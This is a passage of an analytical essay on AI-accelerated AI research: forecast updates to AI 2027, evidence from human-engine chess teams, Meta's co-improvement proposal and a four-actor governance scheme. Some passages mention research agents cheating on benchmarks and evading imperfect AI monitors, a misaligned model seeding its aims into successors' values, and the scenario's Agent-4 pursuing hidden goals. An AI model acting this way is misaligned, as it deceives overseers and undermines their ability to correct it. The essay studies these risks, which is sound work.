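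A common objection to the takeoff is that computing power for experiments would run short. *AI 2027* accepts this but argues that smarter researchers get more out of the same chips and can still speed up the work somewhat.

Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that AI can speed up algorithmic progress more than about 25 times only if it is better than any person at deciding which experiments to run, in what order, and what to learn from each. Under this assumption, people cannot direct the research during the fastest part of the explosion. A company that insisted on keeping these decisions with people would be limited to about a year of algorithmic progress every two weeks, which is still fast but half the speed of Agent-4.

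The model for forecasting when coding will be automated has held up less well. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit to "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from the length of tasks AI can complete. Nobody knows what length would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite length would. Forecasters also disagree about how sharply the trend will steepen, which can produce vastly different dates. Lifland et al. now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

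### How the forecasts have changed

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75% in July. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but the best score on a standard coding test in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. They also acknowledged an error in their original graph of coding ability. Progress was at 66% of the pace shown in that graph, but 104% of the pace in a typical run of their model.

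The weakest result was for AI's boost to research, the speed-up that matters most to the story. According to Second Thoughts, the authors' own estimate put this boost at only 17% of what they had predicted, and the 65% figure mainly reflected things like test scores and data centre construction. One of the authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but only indirect evidence of how much it speeds up research.

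At 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. If growth in chips and staff also slowed as the authors expected, it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The largest change came in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's report on Anthropic that AI now makes overall AI progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is five months ahead of the scenario, so by this measure Anthropic has already reached the stage where OpenBrain is using Agent-3. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately and substantially slows development. They define this as roughly the point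 when a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. After that, people could no longer keep a share in the decisions just by being good at research.

The update uses several methods to date that point:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff's own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
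| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up gained per point of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| The group's main model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods rely heavily on METR's estimate and Anthropic's own data, and an error there would shift most of the dates together. METR also reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%. Such a surprise is a reason both to take the new evidence seriously and to doubt the model.

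Other forecasters drew similar conclusions from the report. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but allows that one could still appear or that the estimates could be wrong.

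The authors do not want their forecast to come true, and they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the plan they published in July, under which the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown" and spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year. Under such an agreement, DeepCent would have been slowing down too, so the opponents of a pause in October 2027 would have lost their best argument.

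## Chess teams of people and computers

Chess machines have become so good that people can no longer improve on their work, a change the AI Futures Project also expects in AI research. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. For years afterwards, a person working with a chess engine (a program that evaluates positions and suggests moves) could still outplay an engine alone. Records of the games survive, so chess offers unusually good evidence on how long people can still improve on the work of a stronger machine.

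### Advanced and freestyle chess

In June 1998, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in the first "advanced chess" match, in which both players could consult a computer during the game. Kasparov used Fritz 5 and Topalov used ChessBase 7.0, according to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*. The six games ended 3–3, and Kasparov won a play-off without computers. The Independent reported that Viswanathan Anand beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1 in the same format a year later. Its chess column had called the first match an "utterly futile exercise". Both matches were between assisted players, so they could not show whether a player with an engine was better than an engine alone.

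Freestyle tournaments came closer to testing that, because entrants could use any help, and some let an engine play for them. About 50 teams entered the qualifier of the first big event, in 2005, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three computers and beat teams of strong grandmasters. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398, while grandmasters are usually rated around 2500 or higher. Their win is good evidence that skill with engines could matter more than skill at chess, but weaker evidence that teams beat engines, since the grandmasters they defeated had engines too.

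Engines playing alone also had successes. In 2007, a 32-processor machine came first among 112 participants in the qualifying stage of the sixth event (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). In *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014), Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who directed later tournaments, looked back on the events of 2005 to 2008 and answered "yes, but..." to the question of whether teams were better. He wrote that teams had better results overall, and that their lead was larger in round-robin tournaments because they could prepare for each opponent.

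The computer scientist Kenneth Regan tested this by having a newer engine, Stockfish 4, grade the moves. His *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013) compared 850 performances from the freestyle events with 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. Teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with Stockfish's choices. But the teams did slightly worse than the engines when Regan ranked the performances by average error size. Stockfish also spent less than 20 seconds on most moves, far less than the players had. The results are consistent with a narrow lead for the teams but can't establish one.

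### When teams stopped beating engines

The best direct comparison comes from the Freestyle Battle of 2014, in which 30 entrants each played 29 games. Anson Williams and a team of helpers won it with 20.5 points, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). After 18 rounds, human-engine teams had won 24, lost 13 and drawn 59 of their 96 games against engines alone, a score of 53.5 to 42.5.

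That is about 56%, but the teams played White, which moves first, in 54 of the 96 games. If they had played White in half the games, they would have scored about 54%. A lead this small over 96 games could still be partly luck. Nickel reports that a private engine on very powerful hardware won four games against teams, lost four and drew 22, so the teams' whole lead came from games against weaker or less well-equipped engines. The teams won 20 of their 24 victories with White, and Nickel concluded that their advantage lay mainly in the opening, where people could prepare in advance.

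By 2017, teams no longer had a lead over engines playing alone. *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a forum discussion of that year's big freestyle event, includes a participant's unofficial estimates of each entrant's playing strength after about 20 rounds. Among entrants who had played every round, the top two were engines, rated 2600 and 2594, and the best two teams were rated 2589 and 2588. These differences are far too small to mean anything. Earlier in the event, the same participant put the share of drawn games at 89%, compared with about 67% in 2014.

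The players disagreed about how much teaming up with engines still helped. In *$20,000 ICUC*, another discussion of the 2017 event, Jef Kaan wrote that he still played better as part of a team. He compared several engines at critical moments and picked the aggressive move that matched his intuition. Another participant agreed that teams were better, but by so little that playing as a team had become "more a question of style than one of strength". Thomas Zipproth, who built a large library of openings for engines, thought that most wins now came from errors in opening libraries or from weak opponents, and that mouse slips could easily decide a tournament.

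On this evidence, teams probably had a small advantage until about 2014 and no measurable one by 2017. No single tournament marks the change.

### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess players have days for each move and may use any engine, so if people can still contribute anything, it should be there. Decisive games have nearly disappeared. The champion won six of 16 games in the final that began in 2009 and three of 16 in a later one, according to the International Correspondence Chess Federation's *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final*. In the final that began in 2020, Jon Edwards took the title with two wins, one of which came from a clerical error. Apart from that error and some forfeits, there was one decisive result in 120 games, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022).

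The next final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and ten wins. ICCF's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025) records that all ten wins followed the sudden death of one of the players, and that ten people share the title. During the final, a contributor to *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (Uski, 2023) predicted that any win would come from somebody miscopying the engine's move.

Edwards described what people used to add to the engines' play. In one of his earlier games, the engines of the time favoured castling, which won a pawn but led to an endgame that the defender could hold. Edwards found a rook move that led to a winning endgame, too far ahead for the engines to calculate. Edwards (2023) explains in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that engines based on neural networks have since closed most such gaps. He thought the main remaining hope was slow manoeuvring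 behind fixed pawns. He tried this in the world final, but his plan needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a player to claim a draw after 50. He changed his plan, and the game was drawn.

The draws don't show whether the human partner still matters, because every entrant in these events is a person with an engine and the results include no comparison with engines alone. Some people nevertheless take the draws as proof that the human no longer matters. In the forum thread *ELO rating*, a contributor points out that the 2024 Candidates tournament had produced 136 draws and a single win, which followed a blunder that was not among the engine's top five suggestions. But the draws could also mean that both sides now play almost perfectly, in which case a person might understand a position more deeply than the engine and still be unable to win.

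### How a weaker partner helps or harms

A person can improve on a stronger engine only by recognising which of its suggestions are wrong. Suppose an engine makes 1,000 decisions, and its human partner corrects 60% of its mistakes but also replaces 2% of its good choices with bad ones.

| Decisions the engine gets right | Mistakes corrected | Good choices spoiled | Partner's net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
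| 90% | 60 | 18 | 42 more good decisions |
| 95% | 30 | 19 | 11 more |
| 99% | 6 | 20 | 14 fewer |
| 99.9% | Fewer than 1 | 20 | 19 fewer |

The partner is equally skilled in every row. As the engine improves, there are fewer mistakes to correct and slightly more good choices to spoil, and the partner starts to do harm once the engine is right about 97% of the time. In general, if the engine is right in a share *a* of cases, and the partner corrects a share *c* of its mistakes and spoils a share *f* of its good choices, the partner helps only when

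(1 − a)c > af

Overriding at random fails this test badly. If an engine is right 99% of the time, someone who overrides its moves at random will interfere with 99 good choices for every mistake. With the engine in the last row, a partner who still caught 60% of its mistakes would help only if they spoiled fewer than one in 1,600 of its good choices.

A game from 2014 shows how hard the mistakes can be to spot. Erdogan Günes had a winning attack, according to Nickel, but several engines rated the position as a draw. Günes trusted them and exchanged pieces into an equal endgame. His opponent, William Fuller, noticed the winning move while Günes was thinking, because an engine called Komodo was analysing it on Fuller's screen. In later tests, Stockfish took three minutes to find the move and Houdini, another leading engine, took 80 minutes. So a person could contribute just by noticing that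 two engines rated a position differently and giving them longer to analyse it.

*"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reports that engines again differ enough for it to matter which one a player follows, and that software has now taken over that choice as well.

Even a good human partner takes time. An engine playing alone can use its opponent's thinking time without interruption and never mistypes a move. A person who always plays what the engine suggests won't make the team's choice of moves any worse, but adds nothing and still takes time to enter them.

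### The cyborg period

*Cyborg Periods* (Kulveit and Hadshar, 2023) defines a cyborg period as the time during which a person working with AI outperforms either one alone. Before this period, people outperform AI, though AI may help a little. After it, the human contribution is "negligible to negative". A comment below the article proposes a test, which is to ask whether the best plan for a project with a $1,000 budget would spend all of it on people, divide it between people and AI, or spend all of it on AI. In the last case, moving even one dollar to human labour would make the result worse.

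Readers of the article disagreed about whether chess had reached that stage. One found no clear evidence that people had become negligible. The reply was that ratings of teams and engines are hard to compare, partly because engines usually compete on equal hardware, and that spending enough on extra computing power would probably make up for the person's contribution. This is a weaker claim than saying people add nothing, because a person can be useful and still cost more than the chips that would do the same job.

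The example in the table suggests that a cyborg period lasts as long as the machine's mistakes are common enough, and different enough from the person's, for the person to find and correct them without making too much else worse. The period is shorter if the machine improves faster or if software learns to find the mistakes itself. In chess, it lasted roughly from 2005 to 2014, counting only the years with direct evidence, and probably longer. If AI passed through the same range of ability at research ten times as fast, those nine years would shrink to about eleven months. As AIs get better at AI research, they could also shorten their own cyborg period by designing their successors, which chess engines did not do.

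People might remain useful in some fields long after they stop being useful in others. In 2023, Kulveit and Hadshar thought that programming was arguably in its cyborg period, while people still clearly outperformed AI at high-level organisational decisions. They expected that many of the most important decisions about deploying AI would be made in such periods, when people with AI are more powerful than people have ever been, and that it might be too late to change course afterwards. The order in which AI masters different fields therefore matters. If AI learned to help governments and companies coordinate before it automated AI research, people could use that help to agree on limits. If it automated AI research first, people might have to negotiate while AI systems were already improving themselves.

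### Experiments outside chess

Experiments in other fields mostly fit the pattern from chess. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in tasks that involved making a decision, such as a diagnosis. Results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating content, such as text or images. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, so most tested AI far weaker than today's.

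Whether combining people and AI helped depended largely on which was better alone. In an example from MIT Sloan, people classified 81% of bird images correctly, AI managed 73%, and the two together reached 90%. Malone suggests that people who are better than AI at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Where AI alone was better than people, as in forecasting demand, it also beat the combination.

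MIT Sloan distinguishes augmentation, where a person with AI does better than the person alone, from synergy, where the two together do better than either alone. Recent business experiments mostly show augmentation. In one described by Fortune (2025), professionals at Procter & Gamble worked on real product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI improved by nearly 40%, matching pairs without it. But the experiment had no AI-only group, so it can't show whether the professionals improved on what AI would have produced by itself.

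Natali et al. (2026) also found that AI helped both individuals and groups, and helped weaker performers most. But groups of people did better than individuals with AI, and groups relied on AI less. The AI performed about as well as an average group member, so the result is weak evidence about working with a much stronger partner.

*Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways of working with AI that all count as keeping a "human in the loop" but have very different effects on performance and on the skills people develop. Self-automators hand most of the work to AI, so a company could keep a person in every process and still have few people who could spot a mistake. In AI research, Anthropic's next-step experiment suggests that people could still contribute in early 2026, since the models seldom improved on the researchers'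 good choices.

### Where chess misleads

The rules of chess define winning, so it makes sense to call an engine right 99% of the time. The managers of an AI laboratory also have to decide what counts as right, including what the next model should be good at and how much risk to accept to move faster. AI may come to predict the consequences of each option better than any person can, but predicting them does not determine how much they matter, or to whom. People still depend on the predictions, however, so if only AI can judge how dangerous the next model is, a board's values may have little effect on what happens.

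The comment that proposed the $1,000 test similarly argues that even if AI were better at everything and well aligned, people would still contribute something very valuable by giving it their preferences and feedback. Better AI made the rook move that Edwards found obsolete, but it does not make this contribution obsolete. However, the contribution only gives a well-aligned system a reason to consult people, and gives them no power over a system that disregards their preferences.

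Chess players can also assume that their engine is looking for the best move, but the committee in *AI 2027* could not assume this about Agent-4. When an adviser might be working towards a different goal, a human reviewer can be worth having even if they lower the average quality of decisions. The table counts all mistakes equally, but some do far more harm than others. With an engine that is right 99% of the time, the partner spoils about 3.3 good choices for every mistake corrected, and so is still worth having if the corrected mistakes are on average more than 3.3 times as harmful as the new ones. A laboratory could reasonably accept many slightly worse experiments to catch one corrupted successor, as long as its reviewers could recognise it.

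## Meta's proposal that people and AI improve each other

Programmers built chess engines to win games rather than to work well with a person. Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta, want AI companies to train AI specifically as a research partner, which they call co-improvement in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. This is the most direct proposal for an intelligence explosion in which people stay involved.

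Meta distinguishes co-improvement from self-improvement, in which people build the first AI system and it then improves itself without them. In co-improvement, people continue doing research with the system they built, and each round makes both the researchers and the AI more capable. Meta calls the intended result co-superintelligence, meaning superintelligent AI together with people who can do and understand more because of it. Engelbart had a similar idea in 1962, when he wanted programmers to build tools that made them better at building tools.

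AI got better at coding partly because companies put a lot of work into it. Weston and Foerster make the fairly modest request that companies put the same effort into research collaboration, with tests to measure the skill and data to train it. Their paper argues a position and reports no experiments. Their employer, Meta, was also interested in the alternative, AI that improves itself. In 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", according to The Decoder's *Meta sees early signs of self-improving AI*.

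### One research question from start to finish

Suppose a team wants to know why its model abandons correct answers when a user objects. Under co-improvement, the work might go like this:

1. Choosing the problem. AI searches old conversations for failures and suggests several to study. The researchers choose this one because it could mislead people who ask about their medicines.
2. Building the benchmark, a standard test of the problem. AI writes thousands of test conversations. The researchers decide what counts as a failure, since a model that changes its answer after hearing a good argument has done nothing wrong.
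3. Designing the experiment. AI suspects that training rewarded agreement and proposes training two versions of the model to find out. A researcher adds a third version as a control, and the team's leader decides how much computing power to spend. AI then runs the experiment and makes hundreds of small choices that nobody reviews.
4. Judging the errors. AI sorts the failures into groups, and the researchers read a few from each. They decide what the results mean, but AI has largely decided which results they see.
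5. Writing the values. Some companies train models on a written statement of values, often called a constitution. People and AI draft a passage on how firmly a model should hold to its answer, and the company approves it.

Only the steps come from the paper, not the example or the division of decisions. Weston and Foerster write that people and AI would do most of these things "jointly", and they give no rule for disagreements. They presumably want people to prevail, since they value human involvement because it lets people steer. In that case AI advises on the large choices and carries out most of the work, much as it already does at Anthropic and OpenAI. The training is new, and so is the invitation to AI to help write its successors' values. A misaligned system could use that invitation to pass on its own aims, and the company's approval would be a safeguard only if somebody noticed.

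### Whether people make the research faster

Weston and Foerster write that big advances in AI have often paired new data with a new method. For example, the neural network AlexNet was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers tried many approaches that failed before they found each pair. People and AI "currently excel in quite different areas", so they should find the next pair sooner by working together.

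As with the business experiments, much of the evidence lacks a comparison with AI working alone. In *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026), a scientist and an AI system improved a search-ranking system by 0.083%, on top of the 0.118% people had gained with their own design. This result doesn't show how much the AI would have gained without the scientist.

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did make the right comparison in *AutoResearchClaw*. Their AI system took ten small machine-learning topics from idea to finished paper under seven schedules of human input, four of which appear here. A paper passed if it scored at least 5 out of 10.

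| Human input | Valid papers | Papers that passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 |
| Three fixed checkpoints | 10 | 5 |
| Six key decisions | 8 | 7 |
| All 23 stages | 10 | 5 |

On one topic, the unassisted system compared eight ways of testing a model, got exactly zero for all of them, and still wrote the paper. With human input, which included instructions to check that the methods gave different results, it produced a usable comparison. Human approval at every stage worked less well than advice at six stages, probably because most of the 23 interventions were approvals with no advice. The experiment's weakness is that Liu and colleagues scripted the "expert" advice in advance. It therefore shows that good advice at the right moment helps, but not how often a real scientist would give it.

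The most relevant follow-up, which Weston also co-wrote, is *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026). In it, an AI agent built benchmarks for other research agents and revised them over ten rounds. A good benchmark is hard, so low model scores count as success if the benchmark also passes checks for errors and impossible tasks. The table shows the results for a benchmark that Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 built about whether authors' replies settle peer reviewers' criticisms.

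| Human direction | Muse Spark 1.1's score | Claude Opus 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| None (the agent chose its own subject) | 90 | 98 |
| A one-sentence brief | 84.4 | 83.1 |
| A detailed specification and selected sources | 43.5 | 65.9 |

Help during the work mattered too. On a benchmark about hidden bugs, the agent was stuck with scores above 92 after five rounds. With three specific instructions, such as to give the solver a job that takes hours, the agent eventually brought Muse Spark's score down to 64.2. Without them, it got the score down only to 88.1.

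These results support the claim that people still add something, but they also suggest that people would add much less if they kept only the strategic decisions. The one-sentence brief contained the strategic decision, which was what to measure, and it helped much less than the detail did. People contributed mainly by knowing how to do the work, and they may lose that knowledge as AI takes the work over.

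The study was small, with ten tasks per benchmark. Only one run was done without direction, and it was on a different subject. Muse Spark also did the quality checks. The detailed specification came with selected sources, so it is unclear which helped more. Li and colleagues expect the pattern to change as models improve.

Other 2026 work also finds gaps in what AI does alone. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) gave agents the background to 152 papers chosen for talks at a leading conference. The agents often failed to reach the papers' key decisions, though the decisions they made instead may not have been worse. In *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026), a case study on telecom support tickets, agents needed human "babysitting" and preferred small adjustments to larger redesigns. It adds that newer agents may not need human direction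 at all. The premise that humans and AI have complementary skills therefore looks roughly right for the systems tested in 2026, but none of the researchers who tested them seems to expect it to last.

*Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) found little benefit from the partnership even now. The study collected 70 research proposals from 35 student teams, some working with AI and some only with other people. Human reviewers saw no significant difference in quality between proposals written with and without AI, while a week of revision improved both. Only one of the 20 research questions had proposals of both kinds, so the comparison is rough.

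### Whether people make it safer

Weston and Foerster argue that involving people in every step is safer because they have more chances to notice a problem and change course. A system left to "solve AI" by itself might pursue a version of that goal that leaves out human needs. They also hope that AI will help to repair its own faults. Some tricks for getting a model to break its rules work because the model doesn't recognize them as tricks, and a more capable model might recognize them.

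The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer gives Meta's proposal some support. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), he observes that leading models have recently failed in ways that people don't seem to have clearly anticipated, so people need to stay close to the work to judge it well. He is wary of the popular alternative of having AI do all the alignment research. Building that AI, he argues, would be the last alignment work people ever did, and they would have to get it right without knowing what problems would come later.

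But Conitzer doubts that people could stay involved once the process took off, even if AI tried to help them. Events might move too fast, or the judgments might be too complex. He compares it to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show whether it wants dinner before its walk, but that doesn't help much with the choice of country. Well before that point, people might approve each step because AI argued that it was safe. Conitzer suspects that judges already tend to defer to simple software that labels a defendant high-risk, and a superhuman system would be harder to contradict.

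People could use other AI systems to check the work, but these have their own weaknesses. In Li and colleagues' tests, the best AI monitor scored about 65 out of 100 at identifying the exact commands research agents had used to cheat. AI judges also seem to favour AI's work. They preferred AI-written sections of academic papers to human experts' versions in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the models. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, gave higher scores to proposals that students had written with AI, although human reviewers did not. A laboratory that relied on such judges would overestimate what its AI contributed and might conclude too early that it no longer needed people.

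### Training AI to be a research partner

Meta's researchers have since begun to put the proposal into practice. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to write research plans. They used AI to extract a research goal from each of thousands of published papers, along with a checklist of what a good plan would need. The model wrote plans without seeing the checklists, and a frozen copy of the model used the checklists to grade them. In a study that took 225 hours of work, human experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the goals. Goel and colleagues leave judgments of novelty and value to the researcher, who states the goal and can revise the plan.

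Li and colleagues trained models to deal with people who change their minds. Ordinary training gives a model a complete task and an automatic check. In their method, a simulated user reveals the task over several turns, with clarifications, new requirements and complaints about bugs. They modelled the simulated users on records of real people working with coding agents. On programming problems presented this way, training raised a small model's success rate from 23.0% to 43.2% and a larger one's from 37.2% to 50.6%. In a separate test on software projects, both models solved more tasks after training but also needed more correction from the user.

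The simulated user also knows the correct solution, unlike a partner in real research. The training therefore teaches a model to follow somebody who is right, but not the harder skill of working with somebody who may be wrong, or of telling them when they are.

The researchers also trained a model to write better by rewarding it on criteria where expert human writing scores higher than AI writing. In a blind test on sections of their own papers, they preferred the trained model's writing to the untrained model's by 16 to 2. Better writing may matter for shared control because people can't decide much about results they can't follow.

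Companies will also need to measure how well people and AI work together. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) argues for testing AI together with people instead of by itself, and cites a 2024 study in which people and AI assessed medical evidence more accurately together than either did alone. A company that only tests AI by itself is unlikely to notice if a new model works less well with people than the previous one did.

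After this training, the small model also got better at problems given in full in a single message, from 36.8% to 42.8%, though the larger one did not. If skills learned for collaboration carry over to solo work, then training AI to be a better partner also means it will be able to work without a human partner sooner. These methods already use a simulated user or a checklist from old papers in place of a person.

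### Clark's doubt and Clune's case for self-improvement

Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, writes in *Import AI 437* that co-improvement is a sensible goal but may be hard to achieve. The paper reminded Clark of a line from the television series *The Wire*: "You want it to be one way, but it's the other way". Clark also says the paper's authors may be "articulating their anxiety in the form of a position". This guess about their motives doesn't show that the proposal would fail.

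A better argument comes from November 2026, when an AI research system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing, on the third day of a run. Clark described such systems as "mostly automated synthetic researchers" whose results people must then work to understand. People then learn from research they took little part in. Mathematics suits this arrangement unusually well because a computer can check a proof, whereas nobody has a comparable way to check whether a new model is safe.

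The computer scientist Jeff Clune is pursuing self-improving AI, the approach that Weston and Foerster advise against, and they cite his earlier work as an example of it. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune explains why he co-founded a company called Recursive Superintelligence. He expects superintelligence to cure diseases and create abundance, and thinks these benefits outweigh dangers that have kept him awake many nights. He believes that somebody will build self-improving AI whatever he does, so people who care about safety should be among those building it. He adds that self-improving methods can make AI safer, for instance by automatically searching models for surprising failures.

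Weston and Foerster could accept most of this, since they also want superintelligence and would use AI to find its flaws, but the belief that self-improving AI is inevitable is difficult for them. If Clune is right about that, a company can keep people in its research without falling behind only while they speed it up. After that, it has to choose between the faster path and the safer one. Weston and Foerster argue that co-improvement is both faster and safer, so they never say which the company should choose.

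### What would keep people necessary

They do expect that time to come. They write that AI will outpace people "in more and more dimensions" and that, if all goes well, the result will be a superintelligence able to improve itself. Co-improvement is therefore a different way to reach self-improvement. Its advantage is that people would have guided each step and learned from it, so the system that finally takes over might have better aims. That could matter a great deal, but people receive this benefit before the handover, and it gives them no power afterwards.

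Yet the paper ends by describing a world in which humans are "always a necessary, but maximally augmented" part of all types of decision-making. They might be necessary because the work is worse without them, as it was in chess until about 2014, when human help still improved the play of chess programs. For people to remain useful in this way, AI would have to improve them about as fast as it improves itself, and Weston and Foerster offer no evidence that it could. Software can double in efficiency within months, while a person still needs years to become a good researcher.

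People might instead keep deciding what is worth doing. Li and colleagues call the choice of which problems matter "a judgment we do not yet know how to delegate". That role may not last, because an AI system that could predict people's choices well enough would not have to ask them. Weston and Foerster also want AI to help develop the values it uses to make such choices.

The remaining possibility is that a rule makes people necessary by requiring their consent before any successor starts work. Such a rule doesn't depend on people being good at research, but somebody has to write it and enforce it against companies that would go faster without it. Co-improvement includes no plan for either. The rule would be easiest to adopt while human researchers still speed up the work, because companies would then give up very little by following it.

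## Dividing power among people, companies, governments and AI systems

Someone outside the laboratory has to enforce any rule that keeps people in AI research after they stop being useful there. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, want to spread that job across society. They treat AI as a fourth actor alongside people, governments and companies, and want the four to limit one another much as the branches of the American government do.

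### Four actors and five kinds of power

In this scheme, an AI system counts as an actor, whether or not it is conscious, if others have to plan around what it does, treat its outputs as decisions, and can't easily bypass it. A fraud-detection system that freezes bank accounts meets this test, and a model that leads a quarter of a laboratory's research probably does too. Courts came to treat companies as actors for similarly practical reasons, without believing that a company has a mind.

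Each actor can hold five kinds of power. The table gives examples of each.

| Kind of power | People | Governments | Companies | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Work and spending | Taxes, market rules | Capital, prices, jobs | Buying and allocating resources on their own |
| Epistemic (control of data and knowledge) | Expertise, open-source knowledge | Public statistics, research funding | Private data and algorithms | Synthetic data, inferences from data |
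| Narrative (influence over how people interpret facts) | Culture, social movements | Public communication, education | Marketing, platform design | Ranking content, synthetic media |
| Authoritative (commands that others accept as legitimate) | Voting, jury service | Courts, police | Contracts, corporate governance | Decisions that people delegate to them |
| Physical | Protest, mass mobilisation | Armed forces, infrastructure | Factories, logistics | Robots, control of machinery |

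So far, AI's power has mostly been over information and narratives. Power over information matters most for strategic decisions, because whoever has it influences how everyone else uses money, authority and force.

AI's authority is also fragile, since it comes entirely from the people and institutions that rely on it. In 2020, the British government used an algorithm to grade students whose exams it had cancelled during the pandemic. The algorithm marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and a public outcry forced the government to abandon it. An algorithm's failure damages whoever relied on it, because the algorithm can't explain the mistake, apologise and promise reform as a minister can.

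Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose some local checks. Communities could veto the use of an AI system after assessing its effects, people could override AI in high-stakes areas, and AI's authority to make decisions would expire unless somebody renewed it. Open-source, public and private developers would compete. The proposal also includes centralized checks. Companies that deploy AI would owe a legal duty to the people it affects, and an independent body could compel the companies to hand over evidence. The law would bar AI from some decisions, such as criminal sentencing. Governments would also build public AI infrastructure so that they and their citizens don't have to rely entirely on companies.

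### One decision under the four-actor scheme

*The Digital Gorilla* gives no example from AI research, but one could be a company that wants its newest model to choose the goals of the next training run and then carry it out.

- The company controls the model's permissions and the chips. Its legal duty gives the directors a reason to refuse if the safety evidence is thin.
- The government's oversight body demands the test records and repeats some of the tests on public computers. If the law bars AI from setting its successor's goals, the company can delegate only the work.
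- People can act as staff who refuse to take part, customers who leave, voters, or residents with a veto over the data centre.
- The model supplies most of the evidence, including a forecast of what the company will lose by waiting.

Suppose everyone agrees to a 90-day trial, after which the model's authority lapses unless both the company and the oversight body renew it. If they can't agree, the work stops, whereas without an expiry date it would continue. This is probably the most useful of the proposed checks for an intelligence explosion, because it works even if nobody spots a problem in time. But if each round of self-improvement took ten days, the model could produce nine successors in 90 days, so the permission would also have to limit the number of rounds.

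The scheme counts AI as one of "four actors" but does not give it equal standing. Among the checks that AI might exert on the others, Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues list outpacing regulation, spreading misinformation and manipulating prices, which are ways of doing harm. None of the checks they propose gives an AI system a right to refuse to train a successor it considers dangerous, let alone to own property or make contracts. AI influences decisions through the information it supplies and the work people delegate to it, while the other three actors also have recognised legal powers.

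The division also has practical weaknesses. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues warn of "governance theater", in which committees multiply and decisions stall, and they say local bodies would have to move "at the speed of code". Their scheme assumes a liberal democracy. The oversight body can judge the evidence independently only if it has AI that can match the company's.

### An intelligence explosion with many centres

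Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect the next leap in intelligence to come from eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions, with intelligence growing "like a city". *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* argues that earlier leaps came from new forms of social organisation, starting with larger groups of primates and continuing through language, writing, law and bureaucracy. They think I. J. Good's picture of a single machine designing a better one is almost certainly wrong.

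Part of their evidence comes from an earlier study, in which they found that individual reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 work through hard problems by producing something like a debate between several points of view. Nobody had trained the models to do this, and amplifying the debate made their answers more accurate. This is good evidence that disagreement helps reasoning, but it is little evidence about who will hold power, since one company can own every side of the debate.

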